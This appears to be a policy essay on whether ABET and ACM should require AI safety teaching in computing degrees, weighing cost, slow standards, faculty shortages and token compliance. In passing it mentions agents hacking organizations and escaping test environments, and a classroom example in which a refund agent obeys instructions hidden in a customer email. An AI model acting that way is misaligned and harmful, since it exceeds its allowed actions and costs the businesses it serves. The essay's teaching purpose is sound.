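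Attendance is weak evidence that ethics teaching has succeeded. *Training Watchdog Engineers* (ASEE Prism, 2021) describes a pilot survey of employed engineers in the United States. Fewer than a quarter said that their engineering education had included training on their responsibilities to public welfare, although ABET had required engineering programs to cover professional ethics for two decades. Some respondents may have graduated before the requirement or forgotten what they studied, but the result still suggests that a required topic can leave little impression on students.

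Universities can also impose requirements without an accreditor. The University of Dayton now requires all first-year students to take two courses, "AI Fundamentals" and "Human Dignity in the Era of AI", according to K99.1FM's *University of Dayton to require AI courses for first-year students*. The requirement applies to philosophy and business students, whom ABET's computing criteria would not cover. An outside requirement is more useful where a department would not act on its own.

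### Crowded degrees

Two more hours on AI safety would lengthen the CS Core by only 0.7 percent, but a committee that accepted ten such requests would add half a course.

Teachers can save class time by covering a social issue and a technical topic together. *Student Takeaways from Two Sociotechnical Modules in an “Applied Circuits” Course* (2026) describes one-hour classes that linked a social issue to a technical learning objective in a second-year engineering course. A machine learning lecturer could similarly introduce AI safety in the class on evaluation by testing models on unfamiliar data.

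This answers the objection for a few hours of practical work, but not for a full required course. A full course would displace 40 hours or more of other teaching, and its advocates should say which course they would remove.

### Standards that change slowly

On CSAB's schedule, ABET's criteria for AI degrees will take three years to reach their first use, from October 2024 to fall 2027.

AI has changed considerably in that time. In her 2025 article on AI regulation, Sharma mentioned "rogue AI" as a long-term possibility and wrote mainly about harms such as misinformation and racial bias. By the following summer, agents were hacking real organizations, and she told Gosier that she had not expected it so soon. If CSAB had written a detailed list of risks in 2024, it might well have left out rogue AI, which dominated the news in 2026.

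Model curricula are revised more slowly, usually about every ten years. At that rate, the successor to CS2023 would appear in about 2034, and departments might first use it in fall 2035. One roundtable participant said that any AI curriculum a teacher manages to find is "probably out of date already", and others wanted guidelines more often than once a decade.

The objection is much stronger against requirements that name current products, attacks or testing tools than against requirements to teach the underlying methods. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks acknowledges that research on AI risk is new and changes quickly, but the book's chapter on safety engineering draws on older fields. It covers fault trees, fail-safes (designs that leave a system in a safe state when it fails) and the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access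 it needs. Engineers used all of these long before language models existed, and a student who learned them in 2026 could still use them ten years later.

A standard could therefore require a broad outcome, such as an ability to test an AI system and limit the harm it can do, and leave the examples to a yearly supplement. The 2026 supplement might have added a case on agents that break out of a test environment. The next one could replace it without changing the outcome. If ABET or a professional society started planning a new standard in fall 2026, the timetables would differ roughly as follows:

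| Method | Likely first use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next full model curriculum | Fall 2035 | A decade of new systems may arrive first |
| New ABET criterion, at the pace of the AI criteria | Fall 2029 | The wording is hard to correct quickly |
| Yearly supplement to an existing outcome | Fall 2027 | Departments may ignore it |

ABET could not use a supplement to add requirements, because substantive changes need public comment. The supplement would have to be guidance, like the advice on AI risks from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology. Small departments might also struggle to revise their teaching each year, although one roundtable participant already does so for an AI course.

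A university can move faster still with a course of its own. *A new college course proposal, "Living AI"* (VandeHei, 2026) reports on a proposed course on how to use AI and how to think about it, which its teachers would constantly update. That would keep the teaching current at one university, but other universities would not have to copy it.

### Disagreement over risks and academic freedom

People who want students to learn about harm from AI often worry about different harms. Hendrycks focuses on large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems, and leaves misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage largely to other authors. Warford wants students to ask whether the benefits and harms of technology are fairly distributed. Either subject could fill a course, and a requirement that favored one would look partisan to supporters of the other.

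Requiring courses to teach methods would avoid much of this dispute. A lecturer who worries most about discrimination and one who worries most about loss of control would both want students to know how to test a system on cases its developers didn't expect, monitor it after release and shut it down. They could teach these skills with different examples. This approach works less well for alignment, because researchers disagree about how likely advanced systems are to develop dangerous goals. A fair class would teach that disagreement and the arguments on each side.

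An outside body would also interfere with academic freedom if it told lecturers what to think about a contested risk, because it would be overriding their judgment and their students'. ABET's existing approach partly addresses this concern, since accreditation is voluntary and ABET specifies topics without prescribing courses. A lecturer could still argue that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated under a rule that students must test an AI system, but not under a rule that students must agree that AI threatens humanity.

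Faculty may resent even a neutral rule. To reduce resistance to new AI teaching, participants in the Singapore workshops behind *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* suggested voluntary participation, recognition and small grants. ABET could run a voluntary pilot before making AI safety compulsory, as its engineering commission did with its diversity criterion. A pilot would also show how much time the teaching takes.

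### Too few teachers

In the 2024 survey, 95 percent of responding departments named a lack of faculty as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses. These were large departments, most of which award over 200 computing degrees a year. One roundtable participant, by contrast, came from a department with three faculty members. Departments outside the main technology centers also said they had trouble keeping AI lecturers, who left for better-paid jobs.

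Cowit and colleagues also found a shortage of training. Some participants said that they and their colleagues didn't know how to teach ethics well. They suggested releasing lecturers from teaching a course to give them time to learn. They also complained that universities reward grants and publications more than good teaching.

Shared materials would help, such as the videos, slides, quizzes and discussion questions on the website for Hendrycks's textbook, but students would still need a teacher who can explain why a model failed. If ABET introduced a large requirement before departments had enough of these teachers, many departments would assign the teaching to whoever was available. A small requirement with two or three years' notice would be more realistic.

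### Token compliance

A department that doesn't want to teach AI safety can satisfy a vague requirement with a single lecture. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) says, based on earlier publications, that separate ethics modules "demonstrably underperform" because students don't apply the codes they learn to technical decisions. Graduates in the Computing Research Association's roundtables similarly said that a one-credit or elective ethics course had left them underprepared for ethical problems at work.

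*Educating the Agentic Engineer* recommends exercises in which students probe an AI system for bias, unsafe behavior and possible misuse, then discuss what they found and what a professional should do about it. A department can fake such an exercise less easily than a lecture, because it is clear whether students found any failures. But the department could still make the exercise trivial by choosing a system with one obvious fault.

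A weak requirement may even do some harm. If a department can meet it with a slide headed "AI safety", its chair can more easily turn down anyone who asks for more. But a lecturer who wants to teach the subject properly can use the same requirement to ask for course time. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the department has such a lecturer.

### Limited reach

Some of the departments best known for AI have no ABET accreditation in computer science and are free to ignore model curricula. They may choose to require little AI safety, judging by how few top schools require security. Jack Cable, an adviser at the US government's cybersecurity agency, found that 23 of the top 24 computer science schools still did not require students to study security, according to The Register.

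This is a good reason not to rely on accreditation to prevent a catastrophe at a frontier AI company. A requirement could still be useful, because people with accredited degrees also build products on other companies' models. Sharma's proposed license would apply to developers regardless of what they studied, but the United States would first have to create the profession.

### Three sample requirements

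The following requirements are illustrations, and no organization has proposed them. They use the forms that ABET and ACM already use.

- **A topic:** ABET adds "AI safety, including robustness, monitoring and alignment" to the topics in its criteria for AI degrees.
- **A core unit:** ACM and its partners add two CS Core hours. One covers failures caused by unfamiliar data and badly chosen objectives, and the other covers limits on what an AI system can do.
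- **An outcome:** ABET requires every computing graduate to be able to "test an AI system for failures that could harm people, and limit the harm those failures can do".

| | Topic in the AI criteria | Two-hour CS Core unit | Assessed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No fixed minimum, perhaps one to three hours of class | Two hours taken from other topics or added to the core | Perhaps four hours of class, plus 30 hours of staff time a year to write a task and mark 40 students' work |
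| Who is covered | Students on accredited degrees with AI or a similar term in the title | All computer science students, where the department follows the curriculum | Students on all degrees accredited by ABET's computing commission |
| What a reviewer could check | Whether slides or a syllabus cover the named subjects | Nothing, because ACM sends no reviewers | The task, the scoring guide, students' work and any changes the department made afterward |
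| How to evade it | Define the three terms in one lecture | Ignore it, or count an existing lecture on test data | Set an easy task that tells students where the fault is, with a low target |

The new topic would reach the fewest students. St. Louis Public Radio reports that Missouri University of Science and Technology expects its AI degree to enroll 110 students within five years. If the university sought accreditation for the degree, the requirement would apply to those students but not to computer science majors in the same department, some of whom will also build AI systems.

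Suppose an online store wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds of up to $2,000. Under the topic requirement, a student in a department reluctant to teach AI safety might learn what "robustness" means without ever testing a system. In the two-hour unit, she could watch an agent pay a customer who had hidden instructions in an email, then help the class decide what the agent should be allowed to do.

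The outcome would require her to find the problem herself. She sends the agent 200 varied test messages, and it issues six refunds that the store doesn't owe, a failure rate of 3 percent. With 10,000 messages a month, the store could expect about 300 mistaken refunds, which would cost $600,000 if each were for the maximum amount. She then stops the agent from paying more than $50 without a person's approval. If staff catch every mistaken request above that limit, the most the store could lose on 300 mistakes falls to $15,000.

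She hasn't made the model more reliable, and with only 200 tests the true failure rate could easily be from about 1 to 6 percent. The store must also pay people to check the larger refunds. But she has found a failure, estimated its cost and limited it, which is good evidence that she has the skill.

The assessed outcome is the best of the three because it gives a reviewer student work to examine. It is also the hardest to introduce, since ABET would require it in information systems and information technology degrees as well as computer science. Students on those degrees may never train a model, so departments would have to let them test one that someone else built.

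CSAB could start with a smaller change to its criteria for AI degrees, which already include an outcome on designing, implementing and evaluating AI solutions. Adding "including for failures that could harm people" after "evaluate" would make programs assess part of AI safety without creating another outcome. If the computing commission approved the change in July 2027 and it followed the timetable of the proposal on responsible use, the first reviews under the new wording would be in fall 2029.
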